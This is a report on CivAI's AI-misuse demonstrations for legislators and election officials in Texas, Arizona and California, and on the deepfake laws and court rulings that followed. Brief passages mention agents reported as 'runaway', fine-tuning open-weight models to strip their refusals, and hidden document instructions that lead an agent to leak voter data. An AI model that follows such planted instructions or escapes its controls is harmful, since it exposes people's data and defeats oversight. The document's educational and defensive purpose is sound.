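# CivAI's AI demonstrations for lawmakers and public officials

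## What CivAI is and how its briefings work

The Civic AI Security Program (CivAI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that teaches people about artificial intelligence by running AI software in front of them. Its audiences have included state legislators, election officials, police and congressional offices. CivAI briefs chosen groups, usually in private. The main part of a briefing is a live demonstration in which the presenters run a program that produces something, often about a person in the room.

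Much of what the software produces is the kind of material used in fraud and disinformation. A deepfake is an image, video or recording made or altered with AI to show an event that never happened. Voice cloning uses AI to imitate a particular person's voice from a recording. Phishing means sending fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up money, passwords or other information. It is decades old, but AI can now write a different, well-researched message for every target.

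### Founders, staff and money

Software engineers Lucas Hansen and Siddharth Hiregowdara started CivAI in 2023. They had met at Qualia, a real estate software company Hansen co-founded. Hansen told Pluribus News (*AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*, May 2025) that they had always expected AI to matter enormously, and that ChatGPT's release in late 2022 persuaded them it would do so within a couple of years.

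CivAI began with state and local governments. In February 2024 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency that writes technical standards, set up a consortium on AI safety. When CivAI (2024) announced that it had joined, it described its mission as preparing state and local governments for AI security risks. It offered them demonstrations and a toolkit for applying NIST's guidance when they adopted generative AI. The states were a sensible place to start because they have passed AI laws, while Congress has mostly debated them. Congress has also debated preemption, which means overriding state laws with a federal law on the same subject. In May 2025 a House tax bill contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

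CivAI's work has since widened. In most of the fall 2026 entries on its *Press* page, CivAI staff comment on AI news, from chip exports to security breaches, but some entries describe original investigation. In September 2026, for instance, Reuters reported that CivAI had discovered several more websites that runaway OpenAI agents had misused.

The leadership has also changed. As of December 2026, CivAI lists Hiregowdara as chief executive, Elliot Lewis, who came from venture capital and journalism, as chief of staff, and Andrew Yoon, an early engineer at the technology company Toast, as head of research. Hansen is not listed. He signed the group's tax return as president in April 2025 and was still speaking to the press about AI in December 2025. There is no explanation on CivAI's leadership page, so it is unclear whether he left or only gave up a management post.

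Donations pay for nearly all of CivAI's work. In its tax return for 2024, reproduced by the nonprofit-data site Siviq, CivAI reported $993,598 in contributions, up from $36,000 the year before. It spent $406,955 and had two employees. Hiregowdara received $161,892 in pay and benefits, while Hansen worked full time as unpaid president. The public copy of the return omits the donors' names.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* that Jaan Tallinn give CivAI $600,000 in general support, almost 50% more than CivAI spent in all of 2024. Tallinn is an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and has long funded work on AI risk. The fund cautioned that some of its recommendations might never become grants, so the figure is evidence of intended support, not of money received.

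### Why software, and why the audience's own faces

CivAI says it builds demonstrations to foster a "gut-level understanding" of AI, and it offers free briefings to civil society organizations. It reasons that people who have only read about a technology tend to have an old or abstract picture of it. Hiregowdara told Pluribus News he hoped that whatever lawmakers did would reflect the present state of AI and not "some outdated impression of it." The worry is reasonable, because AI changes within a single legislative session. A written report on deepfakes can be out of date by the time a committee reads it, but a presenter can switch to a newer model the week before a briefing.

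CivAI's presenters gather public information about an audience member, such as a LinkedIn profile, and give it to AI tools that anyone can use. The tools then produce a phishing email tailored to the person's circumstances, a compromising picture, or a news story about a scandal that never happened. In May 2024, while Massachusetts legislators were considering what to do about campaign deepfakes, CivAI's fake headlines included one about a state aide being fired for leaking sensitive data to China.

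Using people in the room as subjects gives the demonstrations emotional force and makes them easier to trust. Michael Moore, chief information security officer for Arizona's secretary of state, who took CivAI's training tool to election officials, said, "If I make a deepfake of you, that changes you." A sceptic may suspect that a polished clip of a celebrity took a studio a month to make. That is harder to believe of a fake built from the sceptic's own profile, especially if they watch it being made.

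Some of the software is public. The Deepfake Sandbox, introduced in July 2024, lets visitors make a deepfake of themselves in seconds (CivAI, 2024). It then shows them other recent developments, including an AI system that evaluates a brain scan for cancer, and ends with a timeline of risks society may face. Other public tools cover phishing and the opinions that AI models express. In August 2025, after six months of development, CivAI released *We Need to Talk*, a game in which players talk aloud with AI characters. CivAI keeps its more dangerous material private, especially a demonstration of how AI could help someone prepare a biological attack.

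### What a demonstration proves

CivAI says its work brings "a new kind of evidence" to the debate that is "incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand." It has used the word "incontrovertible" since at least February 2024.

The word is nearly right for claims about what is possible. Cloning a person's voice in front of them with a public tool is enough to refute the belief that a convincing clone takes a specialist, or that only famous people are at risk. Officials do hold beliefs like these, and correcting them has some value.

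Legislators usually need to answer other questions, though, such as how much money people lose to voice-clone fraud in a year. That depends on how many criminals attempt it, how often victims pay, and how much they pay. A demonstration measures none of these, and it leaves out the bank that blocks the transfer and the daughter who calls back on her usual number. Its subject is also a legislator with hours of speeches and many photographs online, while an ordinary constituent may have far less for a tool to work with. People also tend to judge how common something is by how easily they can recall an example. A fake of oneself is very easy to recall, which makes the demonstration memorable but may also lead the audience to overestimate how often the harm occurs.

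Uplift is the extra ability a model gives a person to do something harmful, compared with what that person could do without it. A demonstration shows only what can be done with the model. If a model writes a good phishing email in ten seconds, and the scammer could have written an equally good one in half an hour, the model has saved time. That matters a great deal to someone sending ten thousand emails but hardly at all to someone sending one. To measure uplift, researchers would have to give similar people the same task with and without the model and compare the results. The gap between what a demonstration shows and the actual uplift is widest in biology, where a model can produce correct instructions that a novice still couldn't carry out in a laboratory.

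The stated reason for calling the evidence incontrovertible, that users can try it themselves, also applies better to some demonstrations than to others. It fits the Deepfake Sandbox, which anybody can open and test with a difficult photograph. It fits a closed briefing less well, since the presenters choose the model and the task, can rehearse, and publish no record that an outsider could check. CivAI has a good reason to keep its biological demonstration private, but this means that the fewest people can examine its most alarming evidence.

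### Who has seen the briefings

CivAI says it has given more than 100 briefings since 2023, to civil society groups on subjects such as deepfakes and elder fraud, and to government on subjects such as elections and biological risks. In its 2024 tax return, it reported over 60 presentations in that year alone, including those to media audiences. Both figures are self-reported. Together, they suggest either that the pace dropped sharply after 2024 or that CivAI passed 100 briefings some time ago and has not updated the figure.

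Pluribus News named some of the audiences: NIST staff, a multistate working group of state lawmakers studying AI regulation, law enforcement officials from the Washington area, and AARP, a large American association for older people. It also reported that the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 had featured CivAI's demonstration. The article cites no participant from any of these events, so the list probably came from the founders. There is no particular reason to doubt it, but there is no public account of what those audiences saw or what they thought of it.

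There is stronger evidence for other appearances. CivAI testified before a Texas House committee, Moore described the Arizona training himself, and a California legislator spoke on the record about a briefing in Sacramento. Others have also used the software. According to CivAI's *Press* page, the anti-deepfake nonprofit TrueMedia used CivAI's demonstrations in 2024 to explain election risks, and the physicist Max Tegmark showed the voice game at a Vatican meeting in September 2025.

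### Education or advocacy

The founders told Pluribus News that they wanted to give policymakers a "foundational education," and the outlet reported that they do not pitch lawmakers on specific policies. CivAI reported no lobbying in 2024 on its tax return, which fits this account but is weaker evidence than it may seem, because American tax rules roughly define lobbying as an attempt to influence particular legislation. A group can argue for regulation in general all year and truthfully report no lobbying.

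CivAI does argue for regulation in general, and sometimes for specific measures. In October 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* published an opinion piece by Hansen about "AI psychosis," a common name for delusions that develop during long conversations with chatbots. He argued that AI companies should be liable for the harm their products cause if they fail to take adequate precautions. A week later CivAI told NBC News that the United States needed an independent regulator to make sure companies prevent catastrophic misuse.

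The *Journal* ran a second piece, "Unregulated Open-Weight AI Is an Invitation to Disaster," on August 11, 2026, in which CivAI called for policies to reduce the risks from powerful open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how it behaves. Most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, are closed. People use them through the developer's servers, so the developer can watch for abuse and cut off access. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains that nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, and that users can get around the safeguards meant to make it refuse dangerous requests by training it a little further.

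Each piece took a side in an ongoing dispute. On liability, *Less liability could solve the AI chatbot suicide problem*, an article in Transformer, argued the opposite, that greater legal exposure discourages companies from investing in tools that detect suicidal users. On open weights, the Trump administration was then considering restrictions on Chinese models, possibly including an executive order, according to the Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible*. The day before CivAI's piece appeared, Brookings published *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), which argued that open systems are not inherently less secure and that penalizing them would hand leadership to other countries. Two days after CivAI's piece, MacCarthy (2026) complained in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the government's voluntary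 safety reviews apparently left out such models.

There is a decent case that an organization with these views can still educate lawmakers fairly. A voice-cloning demonstration does not favor any particular bill. After seeing it, one legislator may want a deepfake law, another may want more money for fraud investigators, and a third may decide that existing fraud law is enough. CivAI also publishes its opinions under its own name in a national newspaper, where an audience can find them and discount what it says accordingly. Many people with firm political views also teach their subject honestly.

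The difficulty is choosing what to show. The same technology could support very different demonstrations, all genuine. A presenter could have a chatbot pick up signs of suicidal distress in a message, or have an open-weight model find and repair a flaw in a county's election software. An audience that watched an hour of those would leave with different priorities from one that watched itself being impersonated. CivAI does show some benefits, such as the brain scan in its public tool, but nearly all the subjects it lists for its briefings are dangers. Hansen explained why: "We're quite concerned about negative outcomes."

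CivAI's description of its own purpose leans the same way. In its 2024 tax return, CivAI said it was working toward a world that "holds AI developers responsible for the externalities they are producing," meaning costs that fall on other people. Its earlier announcement, from February 2024, used almost the same text without that sentence. The announcement may just have been abridged, but a group that wants developers held responsible for such costs has already taken a position on one of the main questions in AI law.

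So the statement that CivAI does not pitch specific policies is believable in a narrow sense, although the record of the 2024 Texas hearing contains policy recommendations as well as a demonstration. But avoiding specific policies does not make the briefings neutral. Campaigners can use the same format. The Center for AI Policy, which openly promoted AI safety legislation, staged live demonstrations in a House office building in February 2025, as it described in *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition* (2025).

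## The Texas House hearing of 2024 and the training of Arizona election officials

The fullest public record of a CivAI demonstration comes from Austin. On April 2, 2024, Dade Phelan, then speaker of the Texas House, created a select committee on AI and gave its five members six weeks to produce a first report. They held a public hearing on April 29, and the chairman, Republican Giovanni Capriglione, had Lucas Hansen testify about the dangers of AI.

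The Texas House of Representatives' *Interim Report to the Eighty-Ninth Texas Legislature* (2024) summarizes Hansen's demonstration. He used ChatGPT to write a phishing email tailored to the chairman from the chairman's LinkedIn page. He generated a complete fake news article, in the style of a popular publication, from a handful of words. He also turned a single headshot into photographs of the person in situations that never happened, and cloned a voice from a YouTube video. He used free or cheap products for all of this, and told the committee, "Even just six months ago it wasn't this easy."

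Capriglione gave more details that September in WFAA's *A North Texas lawmaker says AI will impact Texas jobs*. The software determined that he lived in Tarrant County, chose the Fort Worth Star-Telegram as the local paper and copied its typeface. It also wrote a social media alert warning of a possible gunman near voting sites in Southlake, his home town, and announcing that most polling places would close early. "Imagine that goes out in the middle of election day?" Hansen asked. He stressed to the committee that this kind of manipulation can be very local. A false story about Southlake City Hall might circulate for hours before anyone with authority noticed it, while one about a president attracts fact-checkers within minutes.

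Capriglione also told WFAA how the demonstration came about: "I asked them to come to the committee and do one against me." He had put on his own demonstration that morning. According to Pluribus News' *Texas lawmakers turn to AI to write report on AI*, he surprised the other members by preparing their opening remarks with voice cloning and words taken from their legislative websites. KENS 5's *Texas lawmakers studying the impact of artificial intelligence hold first hearing* quotes the imitation of Capriglione calling for "the necessary guardrails." He already thought the problem was worth showing to his colleagues, so CivAI's demonstration is unlikely to have been what convinced him. The other four members would be a better test of whether it changed minds, but there is no record of their views before and after it.

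### Raising the cost of a scam

Hansen told the committee that a cybercriminal, or a foreign state trying to manipulate an election, is in effect running a small business whose product is scams. AI lowers the costs of that business, Hansen said, so there will be more scams. It also means that a foreign operation no longer needs staff who sound fluent in English.

Suppose one personalized message in a thousand brings in $2,000, so the average message earns $2. If researching and writing each message takes $5 of someone's time, a criminal loses $3 a message and has no reason to send any. If software does the same work for ten cents, the profit is $1.90 a message, and the criminal will send as many as possible.

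Hansen favored partial remedies for the same reason. He did not expect a complete solution but argued that anything that makes scamming more expensive helps. People can defeat a watermark on an AI-generated image, for example, but doing so takes time and money. Liability for non-consensual deepfakes would probably reduce their number, though it would not stop everyone from making them.

This is a good argument about fraud, but it depends on how much a measure costs the criminal. In the example above, a watermark that costs five cents to remove makes no difference. Stable Diffusion, the image generator Hansen used, is an open-weight model, so a competent user can run it without a watermark. The argument is weaker for politics, because an intelligence service or a well-funded campaign does not need each fake to earn back its cost.

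Another witness, Stanford law professor Nate Persily, also demonstrated AI tools to the committee, including an automated "campaign volunteer" that talks with voters by phone. But he added a caution that Hansen's demonstration lacked, telling members that deepfakes make up very little of what ordinary people see and that the existence of millions of them does not mean they change votes. He worried about overreaction. He said people have become better at spotting false information but worse at recognizing true information, which makes it easier for someone caught on a genuine recording to call it fake. CivAI's public demonstrations of deepfakes could add to that problem.

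### The eight recommendations

The committee listed eight recommendations under Hansen's name:

- Use incentives and regulation to make cyberattacks and misinformation more expensive, for instance by making non-consensual deepfakes illegal and tightening liability.
- Have all social media platforms label AI-generated content.
- Teach the public what AI can do and how people use it to mislead.
- Address the difficulty of enforcing laws against AI-generated content, and prefer civil actions to criminal penalties, which might be too severe.
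- Combine technical measures, such as better detection, with legal ones and public awareness.
- Encourage developers, possibly through government intervention, to adopt safety measures against misuse.
- Keep monitoring AI and adapt regulations and standards as it changes.
- Increase collaboration between AI companies, governments and international bodies.

A legislator could draft a bill from the items on deepfake liability, labeling and civil remedies. The others are mostly general aims. Making deepfakes illegal is in some tension with preferring civil actions, but a state can let victims sue without jailing anyone, which is probably what Hansen meant.

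The wording may not be his, so it is hard to be certain. The committee used software to transcribe the hearing, then used a language model to summarize the testimony and pick out quotes and recommendations. Capriglione told Pluribus News that the first draft was "a little clunky." The committee's clerk spent days editing it, and much of the work was checking that the model had captured quotes and recommendations accurately.

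At least one confused passage remained in the summary, where a single paragraph uses "the bitter lesson" to mean the collapse of AI, then a pattern in the history of AI research, then the loss of jobs. Only the second meaning is right. The phrase comes from an essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, who argued that general methods that use more computing power eventually beat methods built on human expertise. Either Hansen or the summary was unclear.

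The list also makes his testimony look more like a legislative program than it probably was. He gave his view on labeling in reply to a committee question. There was no bill to support or oppose, and the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) shows that every witness registered only "on" a subject. This is fairly consistent with CivAI's claim that it does not pitch specific policies.

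The committee wrote that including a recommendation in the list did not signify endorsement, but it concluded that the full House should seriously consider "many" of the recommendations, without saying which. Texas Policy Research's summary of the findings put a ban on deepfakes in political advertising under "Legislative Recommendations," although Persily, not the committee, had proposed it.

### What Texas did in 2025

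Hansen was far from alone in having ideas about deepfakes that day.

| Witness | Position on deepfakes and AI-generated content |
|---|---|
| Lucas Hansen, CivAI | Liability for non-consensual deepfakes, preferably civil; labeling by platforms |
| Nate Persily, Stanford University | Ban deepfakes in candidate advertising; label AI-generated political content |
| Andrew Cates, campaign-law attorney | Extend the state's election deepfake law to photos, sound and text; make violations a felony |
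| Steven Stone, Texas Department of Public Safety | Extend the law on sexual deepfakes to still images; cover AI-generated child abuse material |
| Justin Brookman, Consumer Reports | Require disclosure of AI-generated content; safeguards against fake intimate images |
| Renzo Soto, TechNet (an industry group) | Consider market-driven tools for identifying deepfakes |
| Kevin Welch, EFF-Austin (a digital rights group) | Do not criminalize parody |

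Hansen's most distinctive contribution was his preference for civil remedies, on which he disagreed with Cates. Others also gave the rest of his advice, so a later law that matched it would not necessarily reflect his influence.

Texas politicians also had a more personal reason to act. Shortly before the hearing, a political action committee had mailed voters a fake photograph of Speaker Phelan hugging Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic former speaker of the US House. The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that Cates brought up the mailer at the end of the hearing. A 2019 law, SB 751, made it a misdemeanor to distribute a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election. The law did not cover the mailer because it used still images and went out just before the 30 days began. Capriglione said the Legislature might need to update the law. In 2025 Phelan filed HB 366, which would have required a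 disclosure on political advertising containing altered media. The House passed the bill, but it did not become law.

Capriglione's own bill had different origins. In late 2024 he released a draft that, according to LexisNexis' *Major AI Bill Coming to TX Next Year* (2024), would have required developers to take "reasonable care" to prevent discrimination and companies to tell consumers when they were dealing with a high-risk AI system. He filed a first version as HB 1709, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, whose definitions begin with "algorithmic discrimination." Hansen's demonstration had not covered algorithmic discrimination, but witnesses from Consumer Reports and the Center for Democracy and Technology had told the committee about biased hiring software.

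HB 149, the version that succeeded, kept the name. The House passed it on April 23, 2025, as Texas Scorecard reported. Governor Greg Abbott signed it that June, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. According to the LEAP Center (2025), a civic education center at Sam Houston State University, its main provisions prohibit companies from manipulating software to encourage self-harm, governments from creating "social credit" scores or capturing biometric information, and individuals from creating sexual deepfakes or simulated child pornography. Capriglione described its bans as limited. A separate 2025 law, SB 441, dealt with criminal and civil liability for sexually explicit AI-generated media.

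These laws come closest to Hansen's list in their restrictions on sexual deepfakes. But Stone had asked for much the same thing, and he spoke as a police officer about cases that prosecutors could not bring. Capriglione was also collecting advice elsewhere. In the Texas House of Representatives' *AI Stakeholder Meeting* (2024), two days before the interim report came out, he listed a stakeholder group, a state advisory council, a legislative technology caucus and a Senate committee's study alongside his own committee.

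CivAI is not listed as a witness at the later hearings where legislators moved toward drafting bills. It is absent from the Texas Senate's *Witness List* (2024) for an August hearing on AI and from the Texas House of Representatives' *Witness List* (2024) for October 1, when the select committee took up legislative recommendations. CivAI's press page labels the WFAA story as testimony to the Senate, but this appears to be a mistake. It is unclear whether any of the 2025 bill files cite Hansen's testimony. A citation would show that staff found the testimony useful, but not that a bill depended on it.

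Capriglione could still recount the demonstration in detail almost five months later, but it had not led him to advocate strict regulation. In the same interview, he told WFAA that some other states' AI laws were "probably too heavy-handed."

### Training Arizona's election offices

In Arizona, CivAI joined a training effort the state had already begun. The Arizona Secretary of State held a two-day exercise in December 2023 to prepare election administrators for cyberattacks, disinformation and natural disasters. Staff from 14 of the 15 counties took part, according to Anchorage Daily News' *In Arizona, election workers trained with deepfakes to prepare for 2024* (2024). CyberScoop names OpenAI, Microsoft, the Brennan Center for Justice and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA among the other participants. For the training, officials made a fake video of the secretary of state, Adrian Fontes.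 Michael Moore, his chief information security officer, said in YourValley's *Arizona officials combat AI election misinformation with bills, security trainings* that many people did not realize at first it was fake.

CivAI's best-documented appearance came on May 9, 2024, at an exercise for journalists. *In role-playing elections officials for a day, journalists grapple with AI trickery* (MacDonald-Evoy, 2024) describes how Siddharth Hiregowdara picked a local reporter, Hank Stephenson, and used a few prompts and Stephenson's public LinkedIn profile to make a fake news story about him committing fraud. The accompanying picture showed Stephenson in an orange jumpsuit and carried a New York Times watermark. "We were definitely surprising folks," Moore said in The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 battleground states are preparing for AI election threats*.

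The journalists then played election officials in fictional counties, with $30,000 to spend and six simulated months until the election, each lasting a few minutes. One team got a voicemail from a deputy assistant to the secretary of state, following up on an email that asked for their username and password. They thought the voice sounded odd, so they called the deputy assistant to check. The jumpsuit demonstration had shown that a voice or picture could be fake. This exercise was at least as useful because it gave people practice in responding to fakes.

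Moore told Pluribus News that he later took CivAI's tool to election officials in all 15 counties and to three or four secretary of state offices elsewhere. Scripps News reported in August 2024 that CivAI supplied his office with educational tools. There is no session-by-session account of what he showed, but Governing's *How Local Election Officials Can Prepare for the Risks of AI* describes the version CivAI offered to public officials that year. Officials could use it to clone a voice, generate fake news stories with tweets to promote them, and write messages announcing that a polling place or voting time had changed. Hansen typed a request in Russian and got a scandalous story about the Governing reporter in perfect English, which illustrates the point he had made in Austin about foreign operations.

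ABC News covered the Arizona exercises shortly before the election. *AI deepfakes a top concern for election officials with voting underway* (Dwyer and Herndon, 2024) describes a scenario in which a fake headline announced shootings at polling places and said that officials had moved the vote to November 6. The headline closely resembles the Southlake alert. ABC interviewed Hansen but did not say who had made the headline. Toshi Hoo of the Institute for the Future, a research group, had also created fakes for Arizona, including deepfakes of Fontes and several county election supervisors.

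Moore described the tool's effect to Pluribus News: "We get a lot more people saying, 'Oh wow, I really get it now.'" He saw these reactions firsthand, but he also ran the training, and people who say they understand a threat may still fall for it.

Similar exercises that did not necessarily involve CivAI provide slightly better evidence. Noah Praetz, founder of the consultancy The Elections Group, told Governing that trainers sometimes slipped in AI-made instructions, such as a fake voicemail from a state official with an unusual request. Participants began to ask whether the voice was real only after this had happened a couple of times. Experiencing the trick during the exercise changed their behavior, if only over a few hours. Arizona could find out whether the habit lasts by sending fake voicemails to trained and untrained offices six months later and counting who calls back. Many employers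 already test their staff this way with fake phishing emails.

It also matters which habit people learn. On ABC, Hansen advised voters to look, for the time being, for the wrong number of fingers in images and robotic stutters in audio. By February 2026, CivAI was warning in *Essential AI Literacy for Elections Professionals in 2026* (2026) that the past year's improvements had produced fakes that could fool even well-informed voters. Calling back on a known number works however good the fake is. Someone still counting fingers, though, would be worse off than someone who had learned nothing, because an image with the right number of fingers would reassure them.

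The 2024 election did not test the training much. In the Arizona Capitol Times' *Few protections for elected officials targeted by deepfakes* (2025), Moore said the state had seen a few relatively unsophisticated deepfakes that year but no influx of AI-generated threats.

### Arizona's election deepfake laws

Arizona passed two laws on political deepfakes in 2024. SB 1359 requires a disclosure on AI-manipulated content posted within 90 days of an election. If a politician goes to court, the content's creator faces a fine of $10 a day until they remove or label it. The other law, sponsored by Republican Representative Alex Kolodin, lets a candidate ask a judge to declare a photo or video fake, but the judge cannot order its removal or punish anyone.

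The timing makes it unlikely that CivAI prompted the disclosure law. The Senate passed the bill 24 to 4 before the May demonstration, according to *SB 1359*, a summary from that spring by the Arizona House of Representatives. Under that version, a violation was a class 1 misdemeanor, the most serious kind in Arizona. Legislators replaced that penalty with the daily fine before the bill became law, so any alarm the demonstration caused at the Capitol did not lead to a tougher bill.

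Neither law has had much effect. Kolodin told the Arizona Capitol Times that nobody had needed to enforce his law in 2024. In October 2025, a deepfake showed Governor Katie Hobbs promising that voters would not recognize the state by the end of her term. It got more than 10,000 views, helped by a repost from a Republican state senator, but did not break either law. Moore called mandatory labeling "a reasonable request," while Kolodin preferred to wait and see. Priya Sundareshan, the Democratic leader in the state Senate, doubted that the existing laws would deter anyone and said she had not known how far the technology had come.

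Her remark came almost two years after Arizona began its exercises. The training was for election officials, and evidently much of it had not reached lawmakers. Moore said that most leaders still did not realize how easy it was to make realistic fakes.

CivAI's limited later influence in Arizona has come through training. The Arizona Secretary of State (2025) did not list it among the members of the state's advisory committee on AI and elections, which included people from OpenAI, Microsoft and the Institute for the Future. Arizona State University built on that committee's recommendations in its AI and elections clinic, whose bootcamps have trained officials from over 20 states, according to the Election Assistance Commission's *Honorable Mention for Innovations or New Practices in Election Administration*. CivAI wrote its February 2026 guide with the university laboratory that runs the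 clinic and with The Elections Group.

The guide includes a fake tweet in the style of the earlier demonstrations, in which a Virginia news outlet appears to tell voters that they must pay for parking at the polls. Few people outside the town would notice the claim, and election officials might never think to correct it. But much of the guide covers the dangers of AI tools that election offices have started using, which the 2024 demonstrations left out. For instance, an attacker could hide instructions in a document, and an AI agent processing it might follow them and hand over voter information. CivAI and its co-authors advise offices to buy government-grade accounts, check AI outputs before acting on them, and be extremely careful about letting an agent change data.

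## The Sacramento briefing of 2025 and California's AI bills

In May 2025, CivAI gave a briefing in Sacramento to the staff of California legislators. California Common Cause, which campaigns on voting and government ethics, hosted the briefing with its technology project, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED). Assemblymember Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat and tech entrepreneur, agreed to let CivAI imitate him.

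According to Pluribus News, Lowenthal called the clones of his voice and image "strikingly accurate." Another demonstration showed how AI could generate fake news stories and tweets claiming that threats had closed polling places on Election Day. CivAI had shown the Texas committee a similar fake alert a year earlier. Such a story can change a result without mentioning any candidate, because voters who believe it may stay home.

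Lowenthal called the briefing "a wake-up call for policymakers" and said AI was developing much faster than the rules for it. His is the only published reaction. The briefing was meant for staff, who research bills and advise members on how to vote, and it is unclear what they thought of it. Lowenthal was probably already more interested in AI than most members, since he served on the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, which handles many AI bills. He did not name a bill he had come to support or a view he had given up.

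His own bills show no obvious change of direction. In 2024 he wrote AB 3048, which would have made browsers offer a setting that tells every website not to sell the user's data. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Lowenthal tried again in February 2025 with AB 566, which Newsom signed. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, called it a landmark bill. Lowenthal also introduced AB 2, on social media companies' liability for injuries to children, in December 2024. AB 566 and AB 2 were both introduced before the briefing, and neither is mainly about AI. AB 566 would do little about what CivAI showed, because CivAI works largely from what people publish about themselves.

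Other legislators wrote the best-known AI bills of that year. A list from the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) credits the law on companion chatbots to Senator Steve Padilla and the law on large AI developers to Senator Scott Wiener. Even a vote by Lowenthal for these bills would be weak evidence of the briefing's influence, since both had wide Democratic support.

### A host with a bill of its own

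In California, a bill's author is the legislator who introduces it, and its sponsor is usually an outside group that proposed it and campaigns for it. California Common Cause set up CITED in November 2023 to look for state-level answers to the threats that AI and disinformation pose to democracy, according to the California Senate Elections and Constitutional Amendments Committee. Within months, CITED was sponsoring two bills on election deepfakes, AB 2655 and AB 2839, and Newsom signed both in September 2024.

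By May 2025 a federal judge had blocked most of AB 2839, and legislators were considering a bill to fix it, AB 502. The California Legislature's *AB 502* (2025), an analysis for the Senate floor, lists CITED as the bill's source. The Assembly had passed AB 502 in April, and the bill went to the Senate's elections committee on May 7, shortly before the briefing. So CivAI, which does not pitch specific policies, spoke about election deepfakes at an event whose host, CITED, had a bill on the subject before the Legislature.

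This may be innocent. CivAI needs an invitation, and groups that already work on AI policy are the most likely to offer one. Many of the staff would have known CITED from its campaign the year before. AB 502 also hardly needed help, since LegiScan's *CA AB502* (2026) records a 75 to 0 vote in the Assembly. No one had sent a timely letter of support when the Senate Judiciary Committee took up the bill that July, which would be odd if CITED had held the briefing to build support for it.

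A less charitable view is that the two groups divided the work. CivAI described the danger, and CITED had a remedy ready. A staffer who has just seen a legislator impersonated and wants to know what to do about it can ask CITED, the host. This can work without anyone planning it. CivAI's restraint may even make the event more persuasive, because the audience hears about the danger from people who don't seem to want anything from them. The groups were also not far apart on policy. Lucas Hansen had told the Texas committee that social media platforms should label AI-generated content, and AB 2655 required large platforms to label some of it.

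The innocent explanation fits this event better, but the other explanation raises a reasonable concern about the format. CivAI could address most of that concern by telling each audience at the start which bills the host is sponsoring. It is unclear whether CivAI did this in Sacramento.

### What the two deepfake laws required

The June 2024 version of AB 2655, by Assemblymember Marc Berman, would have required online platforms with at least a million users in California to find and block deceptive election content themselves, starting 120 days before an election (California Senate Judiciary Committee, *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024*, 2024). Platforms would also have had to label less serious fakes and answer residents' complaints within 36 hours. The industry group TechNet and the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy opposed the bill.

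The final law was milder. It required platforms to remove the worst content only after a complaint, according to *Governor Newsom Signs Historic Legislation to Shield Elections from Deceptive Online Deepfakes*, from the Office of Assemblymember Marc Berman. If a platform failed to comply, candidates, officials and public prosecutors could ask a court to order compliance.

AB 2839, by Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, applied to people who distributed fakes. It covered fakes distributed online as well as those in mailers, robocalls and television ads, though Common Cause's *Three Bills Addressing Dangers of AI to Elections Pass Assembly Floor* described it as a ban on offline deepfakes. The law banned fakes of candidates that were likely to harm their reputation or electoral chances, and fakes of election officials or voting equipment that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. The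 ban began 120 days before an election and, for fakes of officials and equipment, lasted until 60 days after it. Anyone who received a banned fake could sue for damages. Satirical fakes were legal only with a disclaimer in type as large as the largest text on the screen.

Neither law fit the polling-place demonstration well. Both defined deceptive content as audio or visual media, so they probably would not have covered a text-only fake tweet. They would have applied more easily to a fake photograph of a closed polling place.

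### How the laws fared in court

Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos, sued on the day Newsom signed the laws. He had posted a parody that July in which an AI imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire," and Newsom had denounced it. The Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), an account by Kohls's lawyers, states that the disclaimer AB 2839 required would not have fit on his videos. The satirical website The Babylon Bee and the platforms X and Rumble later brought their own cases.

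Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024, writing that most of it "acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel" (quoted in Ballotpedia's *AI deepfake policy in California*, 2025). In August 2025 he ruled against both laws, for different reasons.

AB 2655 failed because of Section 230, a 1996 federal law that bars states from treating a platform as the publisher of its users' posts. Mendez held that California was doing that, and he did not rule on the free-speech arguments against the law. The state also agreed not to enforce AB 2655 against any online service, so for now the law applies to practically no one.

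In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), Judge Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California ruled that AB 2839 violated the First Amendment. He found that the law favored some opinions over others, because it punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one. He also found that it treated speakers differently, since candidates could post labeled fakes of themselves, and that its wording was too vague for people to know what was illegal.

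Mendez accepted that deepfakes pose serious risks and that California has a compelling interest in protecting elections from them. The state lost because he thought it could have protected elections while restricting speech less, for instance by relying on fact-checking and rebuttal. Demonstrations like CivAI's are good evidence of the danger, but legislators needed more help with writing a law narrow enough to survive a court challenge.

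Hansen said in Texas that local fakes can spread for hours before anyone in authority notices. If he was right, rebuttal may come too late, and the case for a legal ban is stronger. Testing his claim would require measuring how long local fakes go uncorrected and how many voters see them in the meantime.

California appealed in September 2025. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), filed in March, addresses only AB 2655. But the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 686* (2026) described the AB 2839 case as pending on appeal in June 2026. The analysis also noted that Mendez had barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against the named plaintiffs only, so in principle the law still applied to everyone else.

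### California's rules in late 2026

Newsom signed AB 502 on September 19, 2026, and it took effect at once so that it would cover the November election. GovBuddy's *AB 502* (2026) reproduces the text, and most of its changes answer an objection that the court had raised:

- The ban now starts 30 days before an election instead of 120. For officials and equipment it ends 38 days afterward instead of 60.
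- A fake counts if it would matter to voters' decisions or to public confidence in the election, whether it helps or hurts a candidate.
- Satire needs no disclaimer if a reasonable person would recognize it as satire.
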